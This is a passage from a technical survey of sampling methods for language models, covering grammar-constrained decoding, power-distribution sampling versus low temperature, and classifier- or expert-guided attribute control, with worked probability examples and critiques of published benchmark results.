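*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), the method with which later papers usually compare their own corrections. ASAp estimates h as it samples. It starts with h = 1 everywhere, as if every beginning led to a valid text. When it meets a forbidden token, it lowers the estimate for each beginning that led there by the probability of reaching that token from that beginning. Later draws multiply the base probabilities by the current estimates. The estimates are never too low, and they fall towards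 the true h as the sampler finds more dead ends. In the 17-string example, a single visit to 00000 reveals every dead end after a first 0, so the estimate for that first bit drops to 1/16 and all later samples are exact.

Descriptions of ASAp differ on what it guarantees, apparently because they cover different versions. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the sampler continues from the same beginning after a dead end and uses the new information only for later outputs, so the first output is an ordinary masked sample. In the example, the chance of 00000 is 0.5 for the first output, 0.28 for the second and 0.17 for the third, and it approaches 1/17 only gradually. Melcer and colleagues describe a version that restarts from an empty text after every dead end. This version is exact from the first output because it removes only invalid texts, which leaves the odds between valid ones unchanged.

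Both versions take a lot of computation on realistic constraints. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. They estimate that 100 ASAp samples for the SQLite task were further from the target than masked samples. The restarting version needs more computation for each output. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for passages of up to 200 tokens that avoided a given vowel. ASAp used an average of 321 model evaluations per token of final text, and it often reached the limit of 2,000 evaluations after a few words.

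Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps part of the text after a dead end instead of starting over. It uses an acceptance test to set how much text is kept. The test comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having it check text drafted by a small one. The samples don't exactly follow the target distribution, because the test runs only when the sampler meets a dead end. Melcer and colleagues measured the remaining difference on a toy model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When the constraint allowed only one of the nine words beginning with A, the KL divergence from the target was 0.38 nats for masking, 0.15 for the compromise and 0.001 for ASAp.

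On the vowel task, the compromise needed 4.2 evaluations per token. Human raters gave its passages 4.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 for masking and 4.7 for unconstrained text. Masking tended to produce misspellings instead of different words, such as "necktube" in instructions for tying a tie that had to be written without the letter I. The ratings come from only 25 prompts, and four AI researchers each rated a quarter of the passages.

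### Revising a valid text with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked sample and revise it repeatedly. Each step cuts the current text x at some position, keeps the part before the cut and writes a new ending with masking. The sampler accepts the new text y with probability

min(1, [p(y) · Q(x | y)] / [p(x) · Q(y | x)]),

where Q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. If the sampler rejects y, it keeps x. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and it leaves the target unchanged as the chain's long-run distribution. The unknown normaliser Z cancels, and every text along the way is valid, so the user can stop at any time.

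The simplest variant, Restart, always cuts at the beginning. Its acceptance probability is the new string's product of allowed masses divided by the current string's, capped at 1. In the 17-string example, a move from 00000 to any other string is always accepted, while a move from another string to 00000 is accepted with probability 1/16. Each step multiplies the distance from the target by 15/32, so the distance falls from 0.44 to 0.21 after one step and to 0.01 after five.

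The researchers prove that the total variation distance from the target never rises and that it goes to zero, provided the sampler always has some chance of cutting at the beginning. The proof gives no convergence rate that holds for all grammars. With ten steps, Restart needs eleven masked generations per output. Variants that cut later in the text rewrite less of it at each step, but they also make smaller moves.

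They tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 36 problems used by Park and colleagues, which involved writing small expressions over strings, writing formulas over fixed-length binary numbers (bit-vectors), and parsing English sentences. After ten steps on the bit-vector problems, Restart's estimated KL divergence was on average five times lower than masking's and nearly nine times lower than ASAp's. The other two variants, which cut at random or at points where the model was uncertain, had about half the divergence of masking.

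### Backing up with AdapTrack

AdapTrack corrects earlier tokens while the text is still incomplete. Like ASAp, it starts with an estimate of 1 for every beginning and lowers the estimates when it finds dead ends. Each dead end changes the probabilities that earlier tokens should have had, so the sampler goes back over those tokens and keeps each one with probability (new probability)/(old probability). If it drops a token, it draws a different one and continues from there. In the PyTorch example, finding that `matrix_rank` is invalid lowers the probability of the first token "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. The sampler keeps that token with probability 0.9% and otherwise tries another beginning, usually the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

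The method is exact in the 17-string example. A run that starts with 0 finds another dead end at each of the next four steps, and keeps its first bit with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. Their product is 2/17, and half of the runs start with 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2 × 2/17 = 1/17.

However, the theorem of Li and colleagues promises less than exactness. It says that the current draft always follows the base model's distribution with the known dead ends removed, and the sampler may finish a text before finding the others. Suppose the base model writes B half the time and otherwise writes A followed by x or y, with equal probability. B and Ax are complete and valid, but a text beginning with Ay ends up valid only 10% of the time. Working through the algorithm gives these probabilities:

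| Output | Target | Masking | AdapTrack, first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| Ax | 0.323 | 0.250 | 0.395 |
| Ay and its valid ending | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.032 |

A run that draws Ax stops at once, without detecting that most texts beginning with Ay fail, so A remains too likely. Even so, most of the distortion is gone, and a sampler that reuses its estimates for later outputs can remove the rest.

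In tests on completing function names, AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking did when the model already tended to generate valid names, and 60% more often when it mostly tended to generate invalid ones. Letting the sampler back up at most two to eight tokens, depending on the task, achieved nearly all of the accuracy improvement.

Li and colleagues also tested closeness to the target with Mistral-7B, using the three kinds of problem from Park and colleagues plus the five-bit task. AdapTrack's average KL estimate was 1.5 lower than masking's and 1.9 lower than ASAp's. The absolute figures mean little because they all include the same unknown constant. The estimate, which compares how often each text occurs in a batch with the base model's probabilities, is also misleading when every text in the batch is different. It then depends only on the texts' average log-probability,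 so a sampler that returned only very likely texts would score better than an exact one. This problem is especially likely with the long SQLite scripts of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, who used a similar estimate.

### A correction from the parser's own state

The repairs so far detect dead ends during sampling. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict h in advance. They draw 1,000 unconstrained texts from the base model and run each through the parser. For every token, they record the token, the state of the parser, the state of the lexer (the component that groups characters into words and symbols) and whether the finished text was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network learns to predict validity from the recorded states. During sampling, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction and rescales the results to sum to 1.

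The lexer state matters because language models often split a word into several tokens. After "(bv" in a bit-vector formula, the parser has not yet received a complete operator, but the lexer state already limits the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`.

The mask still guarantees validity, but the produced distribution may not approach the target. Two beginnings with the same parser and lexer states get the same correction, even if the language model would continue them very differently. Training also needs some valid examples. At the SQLite task's success rate of 2 in 500, 1,000 texts would contain about four valid ones.

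The researchers tested Mistral-7B on 14 bit-vector grammars. The logistic regression was closer to the target than masking on 12 of them. ASAp did worse than masking on average, though the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it required so much computation.

| Method | Mean KL from target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
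| Parser-based, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Parser-based, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

Fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar, plus the time to generate the 1,000 texts. The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it avoided beginnings that force long endings. Of four database queries, it did better than masking on three and worse on the one that joined two tables. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output with the full database grammar.

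These KL figures cover only the valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples, and the researchers rescaled each method's probabilities to add to one over those texts. A sampler could therefore put half its probability on other valid texts without getting a worse score. Since masking tends to inflate the probability of texts that the base model rarely writes, the comparison may understate how much masking distorts the distribution. The researchers did not test whether the corrected outputs were better formulas or queries.

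### Are the more faithful outputs better?

Li and colleagues did test accuracy. They asked models to complete calls to 419 functions from version 1 of the TensorFlow library that have longer names in version 2. They also used 1,000 code files from GitHub and two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with a type checker as the constraint. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B.

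| Test | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow functions, old names valid | 61.6 | 66.1 | 80.2 |
| TensorFlow functions, new names valid | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Real files from GitHub | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

The first two tests were designed to provoke the `matrix_rank` failure, so they don't show how large the gain usually is. The table's results also come from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so they don't test the sampled distribution. With random sampling on HumanEval and MBPP, AdapTrack was 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points more likely than masking to produce at least one correct answer in three, across four models.

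Melcer and colleagues found a gain of similar size on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, when they blocked calls to functions that don't exist. StarCoder2 15B solved 30.8% of the tasks with masking and 31.6% with either ASAp or their compromise. On the one-fifth of tasks where the methods gave different outputs, it solved 22.1% with masking and about 26% with either alternative.

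A constraint can reduce accuracy. On MBPP with greedy decoding, StarCoder2 7B and CodeLlama 7B scored 2.3 and 1.0 points higher with no constraint than with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the type checker. If a checker rejects correct programs, the target distribution excludes them, so a more faithful sampler can't recover them.

Fidelity should matter most when users want varied outputs, such as in fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to expose bugs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used 100 generated files as starting inputs for a fuzzer and measured how much of the tested program's code it reached in an hour. For SQLite, coverage was 28.3% with masked samples, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best Markov chain variant. Closeness to the target doesn't explain these gains by itself. Among the Markov chain variants, those closer to the target reached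 less code, and ASAp beat masking even though the researchers estimated that it was further from the target.

In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) question the target itself, arguing that a text's probability under the base model is an imperfect guide to its quality. If the prompt doesn't explain the format well, nearly all of the base model's probability may lie on invalid texts. The target then depends on the relative probabilities the base model gives to very unlikely texts, which may be unreliable. Instead, they train the model on masked outputs, rewarding those that have high probability under the original model given the input and from which that model can reconstruct the input. After training, greedy masked decoding scored 9.8 points higher on average across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model. The method adds no computation per output, but each new grammar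 requires new training.

One of their ablations supports this criticism. When they rewarded only the base model's average log-probability per token, valid outputs became more likely under the base model, but a 1B model's score at classifying scientific abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288. This tests whether the base model's probabilities are a good measure of quality, but it doesn't test sampling from the target, because the training pushed the model towards the most likely outputs.

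Their comparison with particle and importance-weighting methods is less informative. These methods scored lower than greedy masking on translation into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs) but higher on finding names in text. They also used scores besides the base model's probability and returned only the highest-weighted text, so the results don't show how well a faithful sample from the target distribution would do.

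## Low temperature: sharpening each token or sharpening whole answers

A grammar constraint should not change the relative odds of valid texts. Users often want to change those odds too, so that the model returns its more probable answers more often. They usually do this by lowering the temperature, τ. At each step, the sampler raises every next-token probability to the power α = 1/τ and rescales the results to add to one. Setting τ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and as τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

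Applying the exponent to whole outputs instead gives the power tilt, also called the power distribution, which is proportional to p(x)^α. The reward in this tilt is the base model's own log-probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling produces this distribution.

### One continuation or three

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one continuation, while B has three equally likely ones. With α = 2, the two kinds of sharpening give these probabilities:

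| Output | Base p | Each token sharpened | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Each of the three outputs beginning with B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Token-level sharpening compares 0.4² with 0.6² and makes A less likely than before. The power distribution compares 0.4² with 3 × 0.2², because no single output beginning with B has a probability above 0.2. The exact rule for the next token v after a beginning s is

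π(v | s) ∝ p(v | s)^α · ζ(sv),

where ζ(sv) is the sum of p(ending | sv)^α over all possible endings. Here ζ is 1 after A and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after B. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, describe the power distribution as low-temperature sampling corrected by this factor. Token-level sharpening leaves the factor out, so it ignores how widely the later choices spread. Only at the last token do the two rules agree.

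Low-temperature sampling therefore produces

q(x) = p(x)^α / (z₁ · z₂ · … · z_L),

where zᵢ is the sum of the sharpened next-token probabilities at step i, before rescaling. This has the same form as the result of masking with a grammar. The sum is small where the model is uncertain, and dividing by it makes texts that pass through uncertain steps too likely.

Token-level sharpening can distort the distribution severely even when sharpening whole answers changes nothing. Suppose A has probability 0.25 and B has 0.75, again with three equal continuations after B. All four outputs are then equally likely, and they remain so under the power distribution for every α. Token-level sharpening at α = 4 reduces A's output from 25% to 1.2%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, state that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart in total variation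 even for texts of two tokens. For example, with the earlier probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, 100 equal continuations after B and α = 10, A has a probability of 1.7% under token-level sharpening and almost 100% under the power distribution.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities within that step, as a grammar mask does. In the first example, top-2 sampling removes one continuation of B and raises the other two from 0.2 to 0.3 each, while A stays at 0.4. Conditioning the base model on the three surviving outputs would instead give 0.5 for A and 0.25 for each of the others.

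### Sampling whole answers with a Markov chain

Karan and Du sample approximately from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used to revise masked texts. They set α = 4 and build the text in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072 tokens:

1. Extend the current text by one block, sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a position anywhere in the text so far, uniformly at random, and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block at the same temperature.
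3. Accept or reject the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with p(x)^α in place of p(x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten attempts, then return to step 1 for the next block.

Because the proposals are sampled at temperature 1/α, most of the acceptance ratio cancels, leaving the product of the zᵢ along the new ending divided by the product along the old one. The rule therefore favours endings along which the model is more certain. In the first example at α = 2, the sampler always accepts a move from B to A but accepts the reverse only a third of the time. If each attempt rewrites the whole text, the probability of A rises from 0.31 to 0.45 after one attempt and to 0.57 after five.

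Karan and Du tested three models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). They compared power sampling with training each model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on other mathematics problems with checkable answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem.

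| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
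| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beats low temperature in every row, but low temperature alone achieves roughly 60% to 80% of power sampling's gain over the base model on MATH500. The 1.5-point gain on GPQA with Qwen2.5-7B amounts to three questions. The 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5 is mostly due to poor GRPO training, which left the model scoring lower than it did before training.

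The HumanEval results also depend on the test set-up. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) ran the same methods, and the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.0% of the problems, compared with 32.9% in the earlier test. The Markov chain's lead over low temperature shrank from 9.8 points to 4.2. With Phi-3.5, the Markov chain had led by 14.7 points but now trailed by 3.1.

Power sampling keeps more variety than GRPO. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Azizi and colleagues found that 16 power samples included a correct answer for about 98% of problems, compared with about 90% for GRPO.

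The Markov chain takes a lot of compute because it discards most of the tokens it generates. Karan and Du estimate that, for an answer of 679 tokens (the average length on MATH500), the chain generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Each attempt must also wait until the previous one has been accepted or rejected. Azizi and colleagues, who used smaller blocks, measured running times 10 to 43 times those of ordinary sampling.

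### Cheaper samplers

Some later methods keep the Markov chain but change where it cuts the text. The opening of a solution may determine the method of proof, with the rest working it out. If that choice comes at token 20 of 600, only one in 30 uniform cuts falls early enough to change it. Zhou and colleagues instead cut more often where the base model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, and adjust the acceptance rule so that the target distribution stays the same. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of steps needed grows with the number of real decisions, while for uniform cuts it can grow with the number of tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly concentrates on uncertain positions and skips blocks in which the next tokens are nearly certain.

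Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly instead of running a Markov chain. For each of eight candidate continuations, they sample eight endings from the base model and average p(ending)^(α−1). Dividing one noisy average by another introduces bias, which they reduce with a jackknife that recomputes the estimate with each ending left out in turn. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method took 0.22 minutes per answer and reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 2.5 minutes and 74.8% for the Markov chain.

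Azizi and colleagues generate 64 texts in parallel at temperature 1/α and weight each by the product of its zᵢ, which undoes the local rescaling. They prove that sampling at this temperature is the only proposal based solely on the text so far for which a step's weight does not depend on the token drawn. From time to time the sampler copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling and had the highest score of any training-free method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies a similar weighting to text drafted by a 1B Llama model and reports single-answer accuracy 10% higher than that of an ordinary 8B Llama. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains the model to produce the power distribution itself, so answering needs no search.

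### How close do they come to the power distribution?

High scores do not show that a sampler has reached its target. Karan and Du report accuracy and the likelihood of the outputs under the base model, but not how far the sampler's distribution is from the power distribution. Accuracy stopped rising after about ten attempts per block, which could mean that the chain had converged or that it was stuck.

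Ji and colleagues compared samplers with the exact answer on a problem with four possible outputs. The model is asked for 2 + 2 and either plans (probability 0.4) or guesses (0.6). Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. At α = 4, the probability of planning is 0.165 under token-level sharpening and 0.55 under the power distribution. The chance of a correct answer is 71% under the base model, 74% under token-level sharpening and 86% under the power distribution. With small budgets, their sampler came closer to the power distribution's probabilities than the Markov chain did, but a test with four outputs is weak evidence for texts of hundreds of tokens.

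For real language models the evidence is indirect. Azizi and colleagues found that their sampler and the Markov chain solved nearly the same share of problems at every number of answers per problem from 1 to 16, and took this to confirm that both follow the same distribution. But both methods start from low-temperature text and then favour endings where the model is certain, so they could agree because they miss the target in the same way.

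*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that none of these samplers converges with a realistic amount of computation. In runs of 400 steps, the Markov chain behaved more like a search for higher likelihood as α grew, and got stuck at likely texts. The most likely of the eight endings almost entirely determines the rollout estimate of ζ, because at α = 4, if the log-probabilities of two endings differ by 10 nats, their contributions to the average differ by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. In the parallel sampler, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

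They also plotted the likelihoods of that sampler's outputs for one MATH500 problem. The likelihoods hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although the power distribution should shift towards likelier texts as α increases. This evidence is weaker if the plotted texts came from a single run, as those in their test of multiple answers did. Texts from one run share ancestors and look alike, even when the one text that a user receives from each run follows roughly the right distribution across runs.

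Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by fine-tuning models towards the power distribution, a method they call Power-RLOO. The training loss equals the KL divergence of the trained model from the power distribution minus log Z. A falling loss means the model is getting closer, but the remaining distance can't be calculated without Z. Nor can the loss be used to compare the trained model with the parallel sampler, because the sampler's output probabilities can't be computed. The claim that training comes much closer to the power distribution than the sampler does therefore depends on how the likelihoods change with α.

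### Is the power distribution worth reaching?

If the gains came from faithful sampling, better approximations should score higher. The percentages below come from Talwar and colleagues' experiments at α = 4. Best-of-n here draws low-temperature answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The version with resampling runs 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them.

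| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-n | 67.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n with resampling | 70.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Power-RLOO | answers too short | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 |

On MATH500, selection with resampling comes within one point of Power-SMC for all three models, so a large part of the gain doesn't require the power distribution. Other comparisons favour the power samplers more. Power sampling beat best-of-64 in all six of Azizi and colleagues' tests, though they drew the best-of-64 candidates from the base model without lowering the temperature. Zhou and colleagues report that their Markov chain beat best-of-n in most settings when both generated about the same number of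 tokens.

The trained model's failure on the Qwen base model follows from its target, the power distribution, which favours short texts because each uncertain token lowers the probability of a complete text. Suppose a model stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes ten more tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options. At α = 4, the power distribution makes stopping more than 160,000 times as likely as continuing, while token-level sharpening stops only 0.015% of the time. Talwar and colleagues argue that the inference-time samplers avoid short answers because they don't converge.

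Repetitive text can score highly under the same reward, because once a model falls into a loop, each further token is nearly certain and barely lowers the probability of the whole response. This may explain a result in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which ran Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. On 90 problems from 2022–2024, the sampler solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and less than greedy decoding's 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding.

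The power distribution also weights each text by its own probability, so a correct answer that the model can word in many ways may end up less probable than a wrong answer with only one likely wording. Majority voting avoids this by counting final answers instead of texts. Ji and colleagues tested three base models on three benchmarks, and their power sampler did better than voting in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, where a vote among 16 answers solved 78.9% of the problems, compared with 75.8% for the power sampler and 78.5% for GRPO.

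A smaller exponent may be more useful when someone can check several answers. Talwar and colleagues found that training the Qwen instruct model towards α = 1.5 increased the chance that a large batch of answers included at least one correct one, while stronger sharpening reduced it.

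## Attribute control in text with a learned predictor

Low temperature and power sampling use only the model's own probabilities. Many users want attributes that those probabilities don't measure, such as a formal tone, a particular topic or the absence of insults. No parser can check these attributes in a partial text, so several methods add a second network that predicts from the text so far whether the finished text will have them. At each step, the sampler multiplies every next-token probability by a function of that prediction, which serves as a learned estimate of the look-ahead function h.

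### FUDGE: a classifier for unfinished text

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, condition a language model on an attribute a by Bayes' rule:

p(v | s, a) ∝ p(v | s) · P(a | sv)

P(a | sv) is the probability that a text beginning with s followed by v will have the attribute when the base model completes it. For a yes-or-no attribute, this probability is h, so a perfect classifier would make the sampler exact. The classifier is trained on labeled, finished texts, with every prefix given the label of the whole text.

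In one test, GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to add a line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty", which put "clear" on the tenth.

A second test, in which text had to stay on a topic, shows the benefit of look-ahead. A simpler baseline added a fixed bonus to the listed topic words whenever they could come next, and it often just repeated them. Human raters gave its fluency 2.5 out of 5 and judged 49% of its texts to be on topic, compared with 4.2 and 75% for FUDGE.

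FUDGE completed 44% of the couplets correctly, compared with 21% for a version of the model fine-tuned for the task and none for the unmodified model. Since the target distribution contains only correct couplets, an exact sampler would succeed every time. The total variation distance between FUDGE's distribution and the target was therefore at least 0.56 on average.

### Where the classifier departs from h

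Some of the gap comes from approximations in the sampler. It considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, and in the couplet test it then drew from the top ten of those. It also multiplies separate predictions for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, which is correct only if the three are independent given the text so far.

The training text matters too, because h is an average over the base model's own continuations. Yang and Klein trained their couplet and topic predictors on 10 million GPT-2 samples, but to make translations more formal they used a classifier trained on human writing about entertainment and music. Suppose human writers continue one opening formally 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the base model would do so 30% and 10% of the time. A classifier that predicts the human rates perfectly then favours the first opening nine to one instead of three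 to one.

Balancing the labels, which Yang and Klein expected to help, also changes the predictor's estimates. If 1% of texts have the attribute, training on equal numbers with and without it turns a true probability of 1% into an estimate of 50%, and 10% into 92%. The ratio between the two probabilities falls from 10 to 1.8 unless the user converts the predictions back.

A user can strengthen the effect by raising the classifier's output to a power α. Yang and Klein avoid this because the result no longer follows Bayes' rule. For a yes-or-no attribute, each complete text has weight 1 or 0, and any positive power leaves these weights and the target distribution unchanged. The sampler does change, because it uses the classifier's probabilities for partial texts. If half the texts beginning with A and a quarter of those beginning with B have the attribute, cubing the classifier's output increases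 the factor by which it favors A over B from 2 to 8.

With a graded weight w, the natural target is p(x) · w(x)^α. Its look-ahead function is E[w^α], whereas the sampler uses (E[w])^α. Suppose one beginning leads to a weight of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, and another always leads to 0.5. At α = 3 the correct look-ahead values are 0.365 and 0.125, but the sampler cubes the classifier's output and gets 0.125 for both. Yang and Klein's topic control, which is meant to require that four words chosen at random from a list of N appear later in the text, also contains a power of this kind. The sampler averages the words' log-probabilities instead of averaging over the possible choices, which raises each word's probability to the power 4/N.

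### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replace the classifier with two language models. They fine-tune an expert on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert on text with the unwanted one. The sampler draws the next token with probability

p(v | s) · (p⁺(v | s) / p⁻(v | s))^α / z(s),

where p⁺ is the expert, p⁻ is the anti-expert and z(s) makes the probabilities add to one. It first restricts the choice to the base model's nucleus, so the experts cannot bring back tokens that the base model considers very unlikely.

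Nothing in this formula depends on how the base model would finish the text. For whole texts, the corresponding target is p(x) · (p⁺(x)/p⁻(x))^α, and the sampler misses it because z(s) varies from one beginning to another. Suppose all three models start with A or B with equal probability, and A has only one ending. After B, the base model chooses a good or bad ending with equal probability, the expert chooses the good one 90% of the time and the anti-expert 10%. With α = 1:

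| Output | Base p | Weight | Target | Token-by-token mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| B, good ending | 0.25 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| B, bad ending | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The experts assign the same probabilities to the first token, so their ratio doesn't favor B until the sampler has already chosen that token. In general, though, the ratio carries some information about the rest of the text. If the experts were perfect models of text with and without the attribute, Bayes' rule would make the ratio proportional to the odds that a text with this beginning ends up with the attribute. But those odds would apply to text continued by the writers of the fine-tuning data, not by the base model.

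The table below gives results for the base model, then the controlled one. Higher perplexity means a separate language model assigns the text lower probability, and distinct bigrams measure variety. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt.

| Test | Attribute rate | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, correct couplets | 0% → 44% | 44.3 → 70.9 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
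| FUDGE, on topic (human raters) | 16% → 78% | 37.1 → 40.7 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| DExperts, any toxic text among 25 | 52% → 13% | 25.5 → 32.4 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| DExperts, positive after neutral prompts | 50% → 94% | 29.3 → 45.8 | 0.84 → 0.83 |

Neither paper compares its samples with a target distribution, and these measures can't replace that comparison. Even perfectly sampled couplets would probably have high perplexity, because ordinary language models rarely produce them. For positive sentiment, rejection sampling could have provided an exact reference with about two draws per text, since about half of the base model's continuations of neutral prompts were already positive. The perplexity of the accepted texts would show how much of the rise from 29 to 46 comes from the attribute and how much from the method.

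### Mean reward and soft value

Graded rewards also require a choice of what the predictor should predict. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict V(s), the mean reward of the base model's continuations of s. They sample the next token v with probability proportional to p(v | s) · exp(β V(sv)). They prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between mean reward and KL divergence for a single token, assuming that the base model generates everything after it. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole texts.

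The exponential tilt of whole texts requires the soft value instead:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β r)] = (log h) / β

In an example with β = 5, the base model is equally likely to produce either of two beginnings. The first leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always leads to 0.6. The first has a mean reward of 0.5, so mean-value guidance gives it a probability of only 38%. Its soft value is log((1 + e⁵)/2)/5, or about 0.86, so the exact tilt gives it a probability of 79%. The first beginning is a good choice because the sampler also steers the later tokens, which raises the chance of reward 1 from 50% to 99.3%. The mean value doesn't account for this steering. Overall, the mean reward is 0.91 under the exact tilt and 0.75 under mean-value guidance, whose KL divergence from the tilt is 0.39 nats.

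For small β, the soft value exceeds the mean by about β/2 times the variance of the reward. *VaLoP* (2026), a paper on guiding image models, estimates the mean without this correction. In the example, the soft value ranks the certain 0.6 higher only when β is below about 0.82. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give a case in which stronger control makes this error worse. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. As β grows, mean-value guidance converges on the certain 0.1, while the exact tilt converges on the reward of 1.

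If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the exact look-ahead value of a beginning with chance of success u is 1 + u(e^β − 1), while mean-value guidance uses e^(βu). Both rank beginnings by u, but they separate them by different amounts. At β = 10, the correct factor for favouring a beginning with a 90% chance of success over one with a 50% chance is 1.8, but mean-value guidance uses a factor of 55. For beginnings with chances of 1% and 0.1%, the correct factor is 9.6, but mean-value guidance uses only 1.09.

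Exponential averages also arise when the goal is not a tilt. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) maximises the chance that a verifier accepts the text, subject to limits on average entropy and on how unlikely the text may be under the model. The value of each next token is then a free energy that combines the verifier's reward with the likelihood of the rest of the text.

### Rewards gained and distance travelled

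Mudgal and colleagues tested their method on a small PaLM 2 model. When the reward was response length, steering each token gave more reward than three training methods at the same KL divergence from the base model. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, steering each token barely improved on those methods. The predictor may have been too weak, since it matched human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model.

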